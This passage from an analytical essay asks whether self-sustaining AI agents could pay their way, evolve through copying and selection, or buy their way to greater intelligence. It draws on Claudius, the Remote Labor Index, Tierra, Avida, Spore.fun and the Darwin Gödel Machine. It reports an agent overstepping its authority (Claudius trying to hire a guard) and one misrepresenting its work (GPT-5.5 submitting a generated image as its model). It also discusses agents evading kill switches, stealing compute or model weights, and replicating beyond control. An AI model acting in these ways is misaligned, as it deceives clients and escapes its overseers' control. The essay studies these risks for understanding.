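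They were still easily led into mistakes. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After hearing about thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage.

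The improvement in profits is evidence of growing commercial ability, but it does not show that Claudius could have supported itself. Humans approved its purchases, delivered the goods, filled the shelves and rescued it from bad agreements. Many of the customers worked for Anthropic and enjoyed testing it. Anthropic also does not state whether the profits account for the cost of running the models, which is the largest item in the worked budget, so the shop could still have been far from breaking even.

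Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a test in which models manage a simulated vending business. The test is cheaper to repeat than running a real shop, but simulated income can't pay for real hosting. Anthropic wrote that it opened the shop partly because simulations "only get you so far" in forecasting what agents will do in the real world.

### Could freelance work pay the bills?

An agent without a human to do physical work for it would probably have to sell digital work. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests whether AI agents can do such work, using 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including animation, architecture, audio, data analysis and product design. An agent receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer did, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the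 freelancer's.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. This is also the highest score on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which does not yet include the newer versions of Fable.

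The index also records what the projects were worth, which makes it possible to estimate whether the work would pay. The average was $632.60 and the median was $200, which means that half of the projects cost that much or less. If clients pay only for work they accept, an agent covers its costs as long as

> spending per attempt ≤ success rate × price

The table applies this to the three newest models on the index. The last column shows the most that the Center for AI Safety allowed each model to spend on a project.

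| Model | Success rate | Break-even spending at $632.60 | Break-even spending at $200 | Spending limit in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $17 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $13 | $50 |

At the average price, Fable 5 would lose money if it spent the full $150 on every attempt and make money if it spent less than $100. The Center for AI Safety set the spending limits high enough that most attempts would not reach them, so the true cost may be above or below the break-even point. On $200 projects, the agent would have to spend much less. But it would not be limited to small jobs, because success rates on the index do not fall as projects take humans longer.

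A year earlier, the success rate was 2.5 percent, so an agent could afford to spend only about $16 on an average project, while the limit in the original test was $30. The best models have since gone from clearly unprofitable to somewhere near break-even, at least on these assumptions.

The assumptions are generous. Each project comes with complete instructions, and the index leaves out work that requires direct contact with the client. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that such well-defined, self-contained tasks cannot show that an AI could do a job from start to finish. A real freelancer has to find clients, ask what they want and revise the work. An agent with Fable 5's score would also disappoint about five clients out of six, and after the first few reviews, few others would probably hire it.

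An agent could protect its reputation by delivering only its good work, if it could tell which work was good. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work. Having a separate critic agent review the work improved results, but an automated judge still approved 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, not from the crude 3D model it had built. A client who opened only the picture might have paid for it, but probably wouldn't have paid the agent again.

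Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested newer models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An agent that completes 65 percent of a job would not usually earn 65 percent of the price, because clients pay for finished work.

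### Can profits last when anyone can rent the same model?

Suppose these problems go away and an agent finds a service it can sell at a profit. Its language model is available to anybody at the same price, and if its scaffold is open source, anybody can copy that too. Competitors can then offer the same service and undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of providing it, leaving hardly any profit.

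Some evidence suggests that language models make customers care more about price. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, a freelancer's profile, education, work history and ratings became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who would be hired in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. The hourly rate became more useful, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers.

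Those freelancers were people, so the study is only indirect evidence about agents. If clients care less about education and past work, a program with neither has a better chance of being hired, but it can't charge very much.

Competition is a bigger obstacle to copying than to survival. An agent whose prices only cover its costs can keep running, but it never saves enough to pay for a copy. Even survival is doubtful if rivals have lower costs, and they often will. A person who runs the same software can open a bank account, deal with a website that has blocked the agent, correct its mistakes and cover a bad month from savings. The self-sustaining agent's advantage is that nobody needs to take a profit from it. This might help it a lot against a human freelancer, but it helps much less against somebody who runs a similar agent as a hobby.

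Qu and colleagues accept that earning enough money is a serious difficulty in the near term, and they think it helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agents exist yet. But they argue that one line of work can be enough, even if it is narrow or pays only some of the time.

Scale Labs found that the early successes on the Remote Labor Index came mainly from a few areas, such as sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval. An agent could take only those jobs and ignore architecture jobs, which is a good answer to the objection that agents fail at most jobs. It answers the objection about competition less completely, because rivals move into a profitable speciality as soon as they notice it.

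The safest speciality may be one too small to attract competitors. A surplus of $25 a month would tempt few people to start a competing business, but it is enough to keep the agent in the worked budget running. Other agents might still compete for a surplus that small, and the agent's own copies would compete for the same few customers. A tiny market could therefore support one agent for years but not a growing population. To multiply, the agents would have to keep finding new markets before competition used up the surplus in the old ones.

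## Can copying and selection turn simple code into intelligence?

Competition between copies lowers each copy's profits, but it is also the basis of an argument that a population of agents could become intelligent without anyone designing it to. The copies differ slightly. The more profitable ones pay for more copies, which inherit whatever made their parent profitable, and the less profitable ones run out of money. Over many generations, the useful differences accumulate. Maxwell expected StorJ to improve in this way. The argument has a precedent in biological evolution, which produced human brains from single cells without a plan.

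Evolution needs inheritance, variation, and differences in survival. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that evolution will occur wherever these conditions hold. A self-copying commercial program meets some of these conditions better than others.

Computers copy files exactly, so a child agent can inherit all of its parent's code, instructions and memories. But an agent that rents its language model can pass on only the name of the model. Selection can then improve the scaffold, or favour agents that choose a better model, but it cannot change the model's parameters, which account for most of the agent's ability. An agent that runs an open-weight model could pass on altered parameters, at much greater expense.

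Differences in income lead to differences in survival. In the worked budget, if every descendant earned as much as the original agent, an agent earning $240 a month would become four agents after three years, and one earning $300 would become 128. Luck would blur this difference, but a lasting advantage would still tend to spread.

Variation is harder to get, because exact copying produces none. Lenski and colleagues note that computer viruses copy themselves but need direct intervention to mutate. In most artificial-life experiments, which study lifelike processes in computers, the code changes at random.

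### Von Neumann's proof and Ray's parasites

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. He imagined a universal constructor, which can build anything it has a description of, and gave it a description of itself. The machine follows the description to build a second machine, then copies the description and gives the copy to the second machine, which can repeat the process. If an error gets into the description, later generations inherit it, so the design allows for evolution as well as copying.

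Von Neumann proved that a structure can copy itself in a cellular automaton, a grid whose squares change according to fixed rules about their neighbours. The proof was published in 1966, after his death. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that Christopher Langton showed in 1984 that much simpler structures can copy themselves. Neither result shows whether the copies would ever improve.

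The biologist Thomas Ray investigated that question in the early 1990s with a simulated computer called Tierra, which he describes in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. Ray wrote an "ancestor" program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, and put it in a memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Its descendants competed for processor time and memory. When the memory was 80 percent full, Tierra began deleting programs, mostly older ones and those that made many errors. It also introduced mutations by randomly changing about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

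One such mutation could make a program treat a marker near its middle as its end, so that it copied only its first 45 instructions and left out the part that did the copying. The shortened offspring could not reproduce alone, but it could run a nearby program's copying code. Ray had not designed these parasites, yet they usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

In the arms race that followed, programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and parasites of 51 instructions got around the resistance. Other programs captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. In a longer run, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one, a technique human programmers also use to save time on bookkeeping.

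But the big changes became rare. In Ray's longest runs, program length stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. It then suddenly jumped to between 400 and 800, and he never saw it leave that range. All the inventions Ray describes were ways of copying faster or exploiting other programs' copying, although he had suggested that evolving machine code could "generate any level of complexity". Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, count Tierra among the systems that stopped producing novelty after an initial burst.

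### Avida and the value of small rewards

Avida, a later system, could reward programs for tasks other than copying themselves. Lenski and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but could not perform any logic functions. A program that evolved one of nine logic functions received extra processor time, with more for harder functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and marks every position where they match.

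Whether EQU evolved depended heavily on whether simpler functions also earned a reward.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so a population has almost no chance of finding EQU by luck. The simpler functions provided smaller steps toward EQU, each useful in itself. In the population the researchers studied most closely, EQU first appeared after 111 steps of mutation. Eighteen of these were harmful when they happened, and one of the worst was necessary for EQU.

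This is good evidence for the evolutionary argument, because random changes and selection built something that depended on dozens of instructions working together, without anyone telling the programs how to do it. A real market also resembles Avida's more favourable environment, since easy jobs pay a little and hard ones pay more.

But Avida used a very large search to evolve a function that the researchers could write themselves in 19 instructions. Each run lasted long enough for almost 16,000 generations at the ancestor's copying speed. The fast-copying agent in the worked budget, which needs two months to save for a copy, would take more than 2,600 years to produce that many generations. The populations with all nine rewards tried an average of 12.2 million different programs each. At $430 of starter money per copy, that would cost about $5.2 billion.

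### Copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with a program that a person had written to copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether self-copying programs could arise without a handwritten one to start from. The researchers filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes, which the computer treated as programs in a very simple language. In each round, it joined strings into random pairs, ran each pair as one program, and separated them again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner, but the experiment didn't reward any particular behavior.

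Self-copying programs took over in 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Only three of 1,000 shorter runs of 128 rounds each had a takeover, so these programs were rarely present from the start. They arose about as often when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues turned off random mutation, and the researchers concluded that most came from programs modifying themselves and one another.

Similar results appeared with the instruction set of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. The first programs to spread copied themselves in a roundabout way, and programs that used the processor's memory-copying instructions later replaced them. But in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no self-copying program appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes long, much longer than the first ones to arise in the other languages.

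These experiments make the origin of self-copying code look less mysterious, but they don't suggest that a self-sustaining agent will appear by accident. A program in the soup only has to overwrite the string next to it, while an agent has to hold a wallet, rent a server and find customers, which takes far more than 60 bytes of code. People will have to write the first such agents, as they are already doing.

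### Why ingenuity did not become intelligence

Selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, and the simplest program often does that best. The smallest program to evolve in Tierra had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the 80-instruction ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a more extreme case from Walter Fontana's work around 1990, in which small functions acted on one another to produce new functions. The whole population often turned into copies of the identity function, which produces perfect copies by returning whatever it is given, but does nothing else.

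Random changes also rarely help. Ray calls ordinary machine code "brittle" because almost any change stops it from working. He had to invent a more forgiving language for Tierra, with only 32 instructions and no numbers that a mutation could spoil. Even in Avida, most mutations were harmful or made no difference. Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly because he worried that self-copying programs that evolved on real machines could become viruses that were hard to eradicate.

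A simple environment eventually runs out of problems for programs to solve. Once programs in Tierra had found the best ways to copy themselves and exploit their neighbours, nothing else gave them an advantage. Avida rewarded nine logic functions, so a program that performed all nine could do better only by copying itself more efficiently. Neither environment had problems that planning or understanding people would have helped solve.

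None of this rules out general intelligence evolving in a computer. Biological evolution also favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and it produced people, even though bacteria still vastly outnumber them. But it had billions of years and a very complicated planet. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the behaviour seen in such systems may be only the beginning. Still, the experiments show that copying and selection can go on for a very long time without coming close to general intelligence.

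### Changes that are no longer random

The best reply to these objections is that language models don't change code at random. A model can read an error message, find the faulty line and write a correction, which is far more likely to work than a random change. If, for illustration, one change in ten were useful instead of one in a million, the population would need 100,000 times fewer attempts, and the comparison with Avida's 16,000 generations would be a much weaker objection. An agent can also change its own methods without waiting to reproduce.

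*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tried something close to this with six agents built on OpenClaw. Each had a fixed monthly budget and counted as dead if it ran out of money. After an agent acted, a language model assessed the result in words. Recurring lessons could then go into a policy file that guided the agent's later behaviour. The agents could also rewrite the files that described who they were.

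Over about twelve weeks, the agents began to write less and to choose sites that suited them better, after posting large amounts of text brought little response. Masumori and colleagues report a first income from outside the experiment. The first agent, called sami, is probably the samiopenlife that reported earning $50 in 79 days.

People deserve much of the credit for these improvements. At first, an agent spent most of its daily budget waking every five minutes and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. They also created accounts, repaired failures and added abilities during the experiment, often because the agents had asked for them. *OpenLife* describes no breeding, so the changes are evidence that individual agents can adapt, not that selection improves a population.

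There is also some evidence that language models make rather unadventurous changes. In Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, agents based on models that can interpret images chose pictures from a shared archive, evolved new versions with no set target, and published their favourites. Compared with people doing the same task, the agents kept returning to similar images and were more likely to refine an old idea than to abandon it. Giving the agents different personalities made their pictures much more varied, and in some runs about as varied as the human ones.

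A population of commercial agents that all rent the same model could have the same weakness. Their changes would usually work, but many agents would make the same ones and compete for the same customers. Qu and colleagues add that an agent's attempts to improve itself can damage abilities it already had.

### Spore.fun's five generations

Spore.fun combined language models with breeding. Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched it in December 2024 as a contest in which agents had to make money or die. Hu and Rong followed it for four months and interviewed two of the developers.

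Each agent issued a meme coin, used the proceeds to pay for its computing, and promoted the coin on X. If the coin's total market value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. If the coin did not reach that value in time, for example within 14 days, the agent destroyed itself. A child inherited its parent's settings, such as how often it posted or the style of its prompts, with random changes. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who owned the parent's coins also voted on the characteristics and purpose of its children.

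The original agent had two children, named Adam and Eve. The next three generations numbered six, four and one. By May 2025, all 13 descendants were dead and only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. If selection had produced better agents, you would expect some of the descendants to outlive the original.

The experiment was probably too small for selection to achieve much, with only thirteen births compared with the millions of programs in each Avida run. The contest also mainly tested whether an agent's coin attracted speculators. Hu and Rong found that hype mattered more to an agent's survival than anything in its initial design. All the agents used the same language model, which even a much longer contest could not have improved.

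The agents did become different. Adam and Eve had identical code, but after about two weeks of different conversations, Adam wanted its children to have no features for interacting with people, while Eve welcomed human suggestions. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the agents' memories and the randomness in language models' output, not to real intention. A child could inherit these differences, but there is no evidence that either attitude made an agent better at earning money.

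Hu and Rong see more promise in the environment. Automated traders called snipers bought up new coins the moment they appeared, which wiped out one generation. Later generations launched their coins in ways that made this harder, and within three months the defences had gone through several versions. Tierra never had outside opponents that kept changing their tactics. But Spore.fun's developers wrote the defences, so the arms race depended on people. Hu and Rong acknowledge that the experiment was short and did not show open-ended evolution, the continuing production of novelty that Tierra also lacked.

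### When the simpler agent wins

Selection would favor profit even in a large, well-run population of agents, and the most profitable agent may not be the most intelligent. Suppose the agent in the worked budget, which earns $240 a month, has a rival that uses a much cheaper model. The rival can do only easy jobs and earns $180 a month. Their other costs are the same, and each saves two months' costs to start a copy.

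| | More capable agent | Simpler agent |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue | $240 | $180 |
| Model cost | $150 | $40 |
| Other costs | $65 | $65 |
| Surplus | $25 | $75 |
| Starter money for a copy | $430 | $210 |
| Months to save for a copy | about 17 | about 3 |

The simpler agent copies itself about six times as fast, although it earns less and can do less. To keep up, the more capable agent would need revenue of about $369 a month, more than twice the simpler agent's. The simpler agent wins because it takes fewer resources to copy, like the 22-instruction program in Tierra.

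Selection for persistence can favour traits that have even less to do with intelligence. An agent will probably last longer if its host ignores complaints or its kill switch has stopped working. A population could therefore become harder to get rid of while its members stayed only as capable as before, or became less capable.

Selection favors intelligence when it brings in more money than it costs. This may become more common, because good models keep getting cheaper and difficult work pays better than easy work. If a more capable model raised an agent's revenue to $500 a month for the same $215 of costs, that agent would multiply faster than the simple one, at least until its competitors rented the same model.

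## Could an agent spend its profits on becoming more intelligent?

An agent with money doesn't have to wait for selection to produce more intelligent descendants. It could try to buy intelligence directly. This is the idea behind the escalation argument, which has three steps:

1. An agent's income buys computation.
2. The computation makes the agent more capable.
3. A more capable agent earns more, so it can buy more computation, and the cycle repeats.

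Some builders hope that an agent could use its profits to become more intelligent. *I Helped Build an AI That Can Die*, a blog post presented as written by Anthropic's model Claude, describes a trading agent that had to pay its own daily rent. The agent could spend its profits on a longer context window, which lets a model take in more text at once, and eventually on clusters of processors. According to the post, "The more intelligence it purchases, the better it trades." When the post was written, the agent had enough money for about 16 days and had not yet made a trade, so the post shows only that people find the idea attractive.

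### Good's intelligence explosion

The escalation argument is a commercial version of an older one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and the improved system makes the next improvement.

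Good's argument starts with a machine that can already design machines better than any person can. A self-sustaining agent would start far below that level and have to pay for improvements out of its profits. Even Good's machine might not cause an explosion, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that whether an explosion happens depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer than one.

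Suppose an agent spends $100 on becoming more capable, and the improvement brings in $50 of extra profit before becoming outdated. The agent can spend that $50 on a second improvement, which brings in $25, and so on. The agent will never spend more than $200 in total, however many rounds it completes. But if every $100 brings in $120, the agent has about $620 to spend after ten rounds. For the loop to keep growing, each round must return more than it cost, and the return must come from greater ability, not just from running more copies of the agent.

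The length of a round also matters. In the first reactor, each split caused an average of 1.0006 more. The reaction doubled only every two minutes because it depended on a small share of neutrons that came out late. Yudkowsky notes that if all the neutrons had come out immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An agent that can reinvest every week will grow much faster than one that has to wait a year, even if both make the same profit on each round.

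Yudkowsky gives arguments for both high and low returns. For many computing problems, each gain in performance requires several times as much computing power as the last, which would make returns shrink quickly. But human ancestors did not need longer and longer periods of evolution for each large gain in brainpower. Neither argument settles the question for an agent that rents its language model, because its returns depend on what it can buy. It can pay for more running time, a better rented model, improvements to its scaffold, or the training of a new model.

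### More running time

The agent in the worked budget can afford to run its model for only about five hours a day. It could use more hours to serve waiting customers, think longer about one job or attempt a job several times. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. But the agent still has to recognise which attempt succeeded, and the Remote Labor Index found that agents overrate their own work.

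Extra running time is also a poor substitute for a better model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses older research to estimate how well one can replace the other. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Its figures imply that one more point on the index is worth about as much as 16 to 35 percent more running time. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The difference compounds over those 16 points, so the older model would need about 11 to 120 times as much running time to do the same work.

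The range is very wide, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that the research behind it is out of date. The range also applies only if the older model could eventually do the work, and some jobs will be beyond that model no matter how long it runs.

### A better rented model

An agent with money to spare would therefore often do better to rent a more capable model, which takes effect immediately and requires no research. If the model is good enough to win better-paid work, it may pay for itself within days, making this the fastest of the four ways to reinvest.

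But an agent can rent only the models that companies offer. Once it uses the best one, it cannot buy a better one at any price, so the second step of the escalation argument fails. The agent could spend more on running time or copies, but it would have to wait for a company to release a better model. Its competitors could then rent that model too, so the extra income might not last.

### Improving the scaffold

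The scaffold offers more scope for self-improvement, because it is ordinary code and language models can write code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical program called the Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can produce such a proof for a complicated program in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

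The system started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, it picked an agent from an archive, and a separate language model read the records of that agent's failures and suggested an improvement. The agent then made the change to its own code. The system tested the new version on programming problems and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. Even a version that scored worse than its parent could stay, because it might lead to a better one later.

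After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of SWE-bench problems, compared with 20 percent for the original. The changes included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

This was recursive self-improvement on a small scale. To measure how much the recursion mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent, rather than the improved agents, made all the changes. That version reached 39 percent, so recursion accounted for about 11 of the 30 points gained. The split is uncertain because the researchers tested even their best agents on at most 200 problems.

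Self-modification was also risky, since only about half of the new versions could still edit code. When the researchers removed the archive and kept only the latest working version, the system reached just 23 percent. A commercial agent that experimented on its only running copy could easily break it and go out of business.

One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 for each new version. A single version therefore cost more than the agent in the worked budget spends in total each month. With a surplus of $25 a month, the agent would need 73 years to save for a run. If somebody lent it the money and its income rose in proportion to its test score, from $240 to $600 a month, it would still need about five years to earn back the $22,000, and the improvement would probably be out of date long before then.

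A large population could afford this more easily, because one agent can pay for an improvement and the rest can copy it. A cost of $22,000 split among 1,000 agents is only $22 each. The agents could get some improvements for free, since Zhang and colleagues published their code, though the agents' competitors could use it too.

### How far can a better scaffold go?

Later systems have scored higher. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports 56.7 percent on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that a system by Liu and colleagues reached 78.3 percent on a set with the same name. These systems use different language models, so self-improvement doesn't account for all of the difference.

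*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another agent, Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its tools while it works on a problem instead of in a long search beforehand. Zhang and colleagues kept the procedure for choosing agents from the archive fixed. Newer systems called Hyperagents can rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

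All these agents still depend on a language model, and changing the model can matter more than improving the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues also ran their system on Polyglot, a test of programming in several languages, using OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the problems. They then tested other models in both the original and the improved scaffold.

| Language model | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold |
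|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without changing the scaffold, helped slightly more than the entire self-improvement run. Once the agent had a better model, the improved scaffold added only about one percentage point.

The results on SWE-bench were more favourable to the scaffold. The version that Zhang and colleagues developed on that benchmark raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19 to 59.5 percent. But such an elaborate scaffold may not keep its advantage. Two months after the researchers first published these results, the far simpler mini-SWE-agent reached 65 percent with a newer model.

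Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause "growth spurts" when it improves one part of a system quickly while another part limits the whole system. For example, if half of an agent's failures come from its scaffold and half from its model, even a perfect scaffold can remove only half of them, so the agent might improve quickly for a while and then stop improving.

An agent can also improve much more easily when a computer can check its answers. SWE-bench runs tests on every attempted repair, so an agent can try many changes and keep the ones that work. An agent that sells logos or market research has to learn from a few clients, who may not explain what they disliked. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could therefore improve quickly at "narrow" tasks, such as making algorithms faster, without improving as much at the broader range of work that people pay for. This would weaken the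 third step of the escalation argument, because a higher test score would not bring in much more money.

### Training a new model

To become much more intelligent than the best available model, an agent would probably have to train a better one. Zhang and colleagues considered letting their system retrain its own language model, but left this for future work because retraining takes so much computing power.

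Suppose a training run costs $100 million and each copy of an agent makes a profit of $1,000 a month, 40 times the surplus in the worked budget. To pay for the run, about 8,300 copies would have to save all their profit for a year, or 1,000 copies for more than eight years. If each copy made a profit of only $25 a month, more than 330,000 copies would have to save for a year. At the rate researchers measured, x402 payments on the Base network would take 13 years to add up to $100 million.

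The assumed $100 million also leaves out most of the research behind a leading model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. At the same ratio, a $100 million run would require $1 billion of computing in total, or about 83,000 copy-years of profit. The company would also have to pay its researchers. An agent could skip many of the experiments by following published methods, but it would then be making a kind of model that others already know how to make.

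Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. If the cost of the $100 million model fell at this rate while the agents saved, they could afford it much sooner.

| Copies, each saving $1,000 a month | Wait if the cost stays at $100 million | Wait if the cost falls by two-thirds a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 8,300 years | about 6.5 years |
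| 100 | 83 years | about 3 years |
| 1,000 | just over 8 years | about 1.5 years |

As costs fall, agents might eventually be able to afford to train a capable model, but by the time they could afford this one, it would be several years behind. Companies have increased the computing used to train notable models by four to five times a year since 2010, and one of them would probably be selling or giving away something better. Costs may also fall more slowly for small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found efficiency gains of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the scale of the leading models.

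An agent could also steal computing power. In Yudkowsky's description of an intelligence explosion, an AI buys or steals access to far more hardware. Break-ins may be getting easier to attempt. According to the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 470*, a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that people reported software vulnerabilities at a much higher rate in 2026. But people can also repair the vulnerabilities they know about.

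An agent that stole computing time would avoid paying for the training run, but it would still need the same amount of hardware. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per processor, $100 million pays for 10,000 processors for about seven months. The agent would have to use all of them for that long without their owners noticing. Stealing a finished model would be much easier because it is just a large file. The agent would have a better model, but it still wouldn't be able to make the next one.

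Instead of renting a model, an agent can give an open-weight model additional training, which is cheaper than training one from scratch. Clark describes an example of a model helping to improve itself in this way. In a system called SPADE, a language model designs practice environments, such as games, and then learns by trying to solve them. The training raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter model on one group of tests by 8.1 points, to 58.3. Clark notes, though, that the method does not take a model far beyond what the designer of the environments can imagine.

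### Getting better models for free

The cost of training may not matter much, because an agent can become more intelligent without paying for the research. Companies release better models every few months, and the agent only has to switch to them.

The best success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than a year. An agent could have gained most of that increase just by switching to newer models, without making any improvements of its own. Even an agent with no savings would become more capable this way, as long as it could pay to run the new model.

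An agent that runs an open-weight model would get the improvements later, because these models trail the best ones that companies rent out. If open-weight models stayed one year behind, the agent would get every improvement a year late, but its abilities would still grow as quickly as everyone else's. Its growth would slow only if the gap widened.

Two of the self-improving systems give a rough idea of how quickly open-weight models catch up. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached its 50 percent on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models available to rent in late 2024. Liu and colleagues reached 78.3 percent with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two systems used different scaffolds and samples of problems, so the comparison is imprecise. Still, it suggests that in about two years or less, people could download a model that was better at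 this kind of work than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Even if the escalation argument fails, agents could still advance beyond their present level. Agents that can't afford to train models could still use the models available in 2028, so their inability to train models doesn't show that they are harmless.

But this kind of improvement is very different from a runaway, because the agent improves only as fast as the AI industry does, and everybody else can use the same models. Competitors can use them to offer cheaper services, and hosting companies can use them to find unwanted programs. The agent's advantage would be mainly over people who were slow to upgrade. That advantage might be enough to make money or cause damage, but it would not leave human intelligence "far behind", the outcome Good predicted.

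### The loop inside AI companies

The companies that train language models have the money, processors and researchers that a self-sustaining agent lacks. If AI can speed up its own development, that should happen at those companies first.

Cunningham and colleagues collected several measures that the companies published in 2026. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The amount of code each engineer added per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 percent of Anthropic's comparisons, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

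These figures show that AI now does a great deal of work inside the companies, but they are weaker evidence that research has sped up. Engineers can write eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, and OpenAI's figure measures how much it uses the models rather than how much it benefits from them. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported becoming only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and people may overestimate the benefit.

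According to Clark, METR also looked for acceleration in the results of seven areas of algorithmic research, including the training of small language models, image recognition and chess software. It could attribute some advances in two areas to language models but found no measurable acceleration overall. This suggests that large gains in coding have not yet led to equally large gains in research, though unpublished work inside the companies could be progressing faster.

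Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or processors. They multiply three quantities:

> return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

They estimate the first quantity at about 1, because algorithms have recently become more efficient at about the same rate as research effort has grown. The third is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must make research at least 15 percent more productive.

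To check whether it does, they spread the engineers' estimate of a fourfold productivity gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9 percent per point, roughly three-fifths of the 15 percent the loop needs. The engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach 15 percent. If their productivity had actually only doubled, the gain would be about 4 percent per point.

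Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is rough. It uses an average over the whole period, although each new model seems to help researchers more than the last. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But researchers may run short of processors for experiments, or find that the remaining improvements are harder to make. An agent would meet these problems much sooner than a large company.

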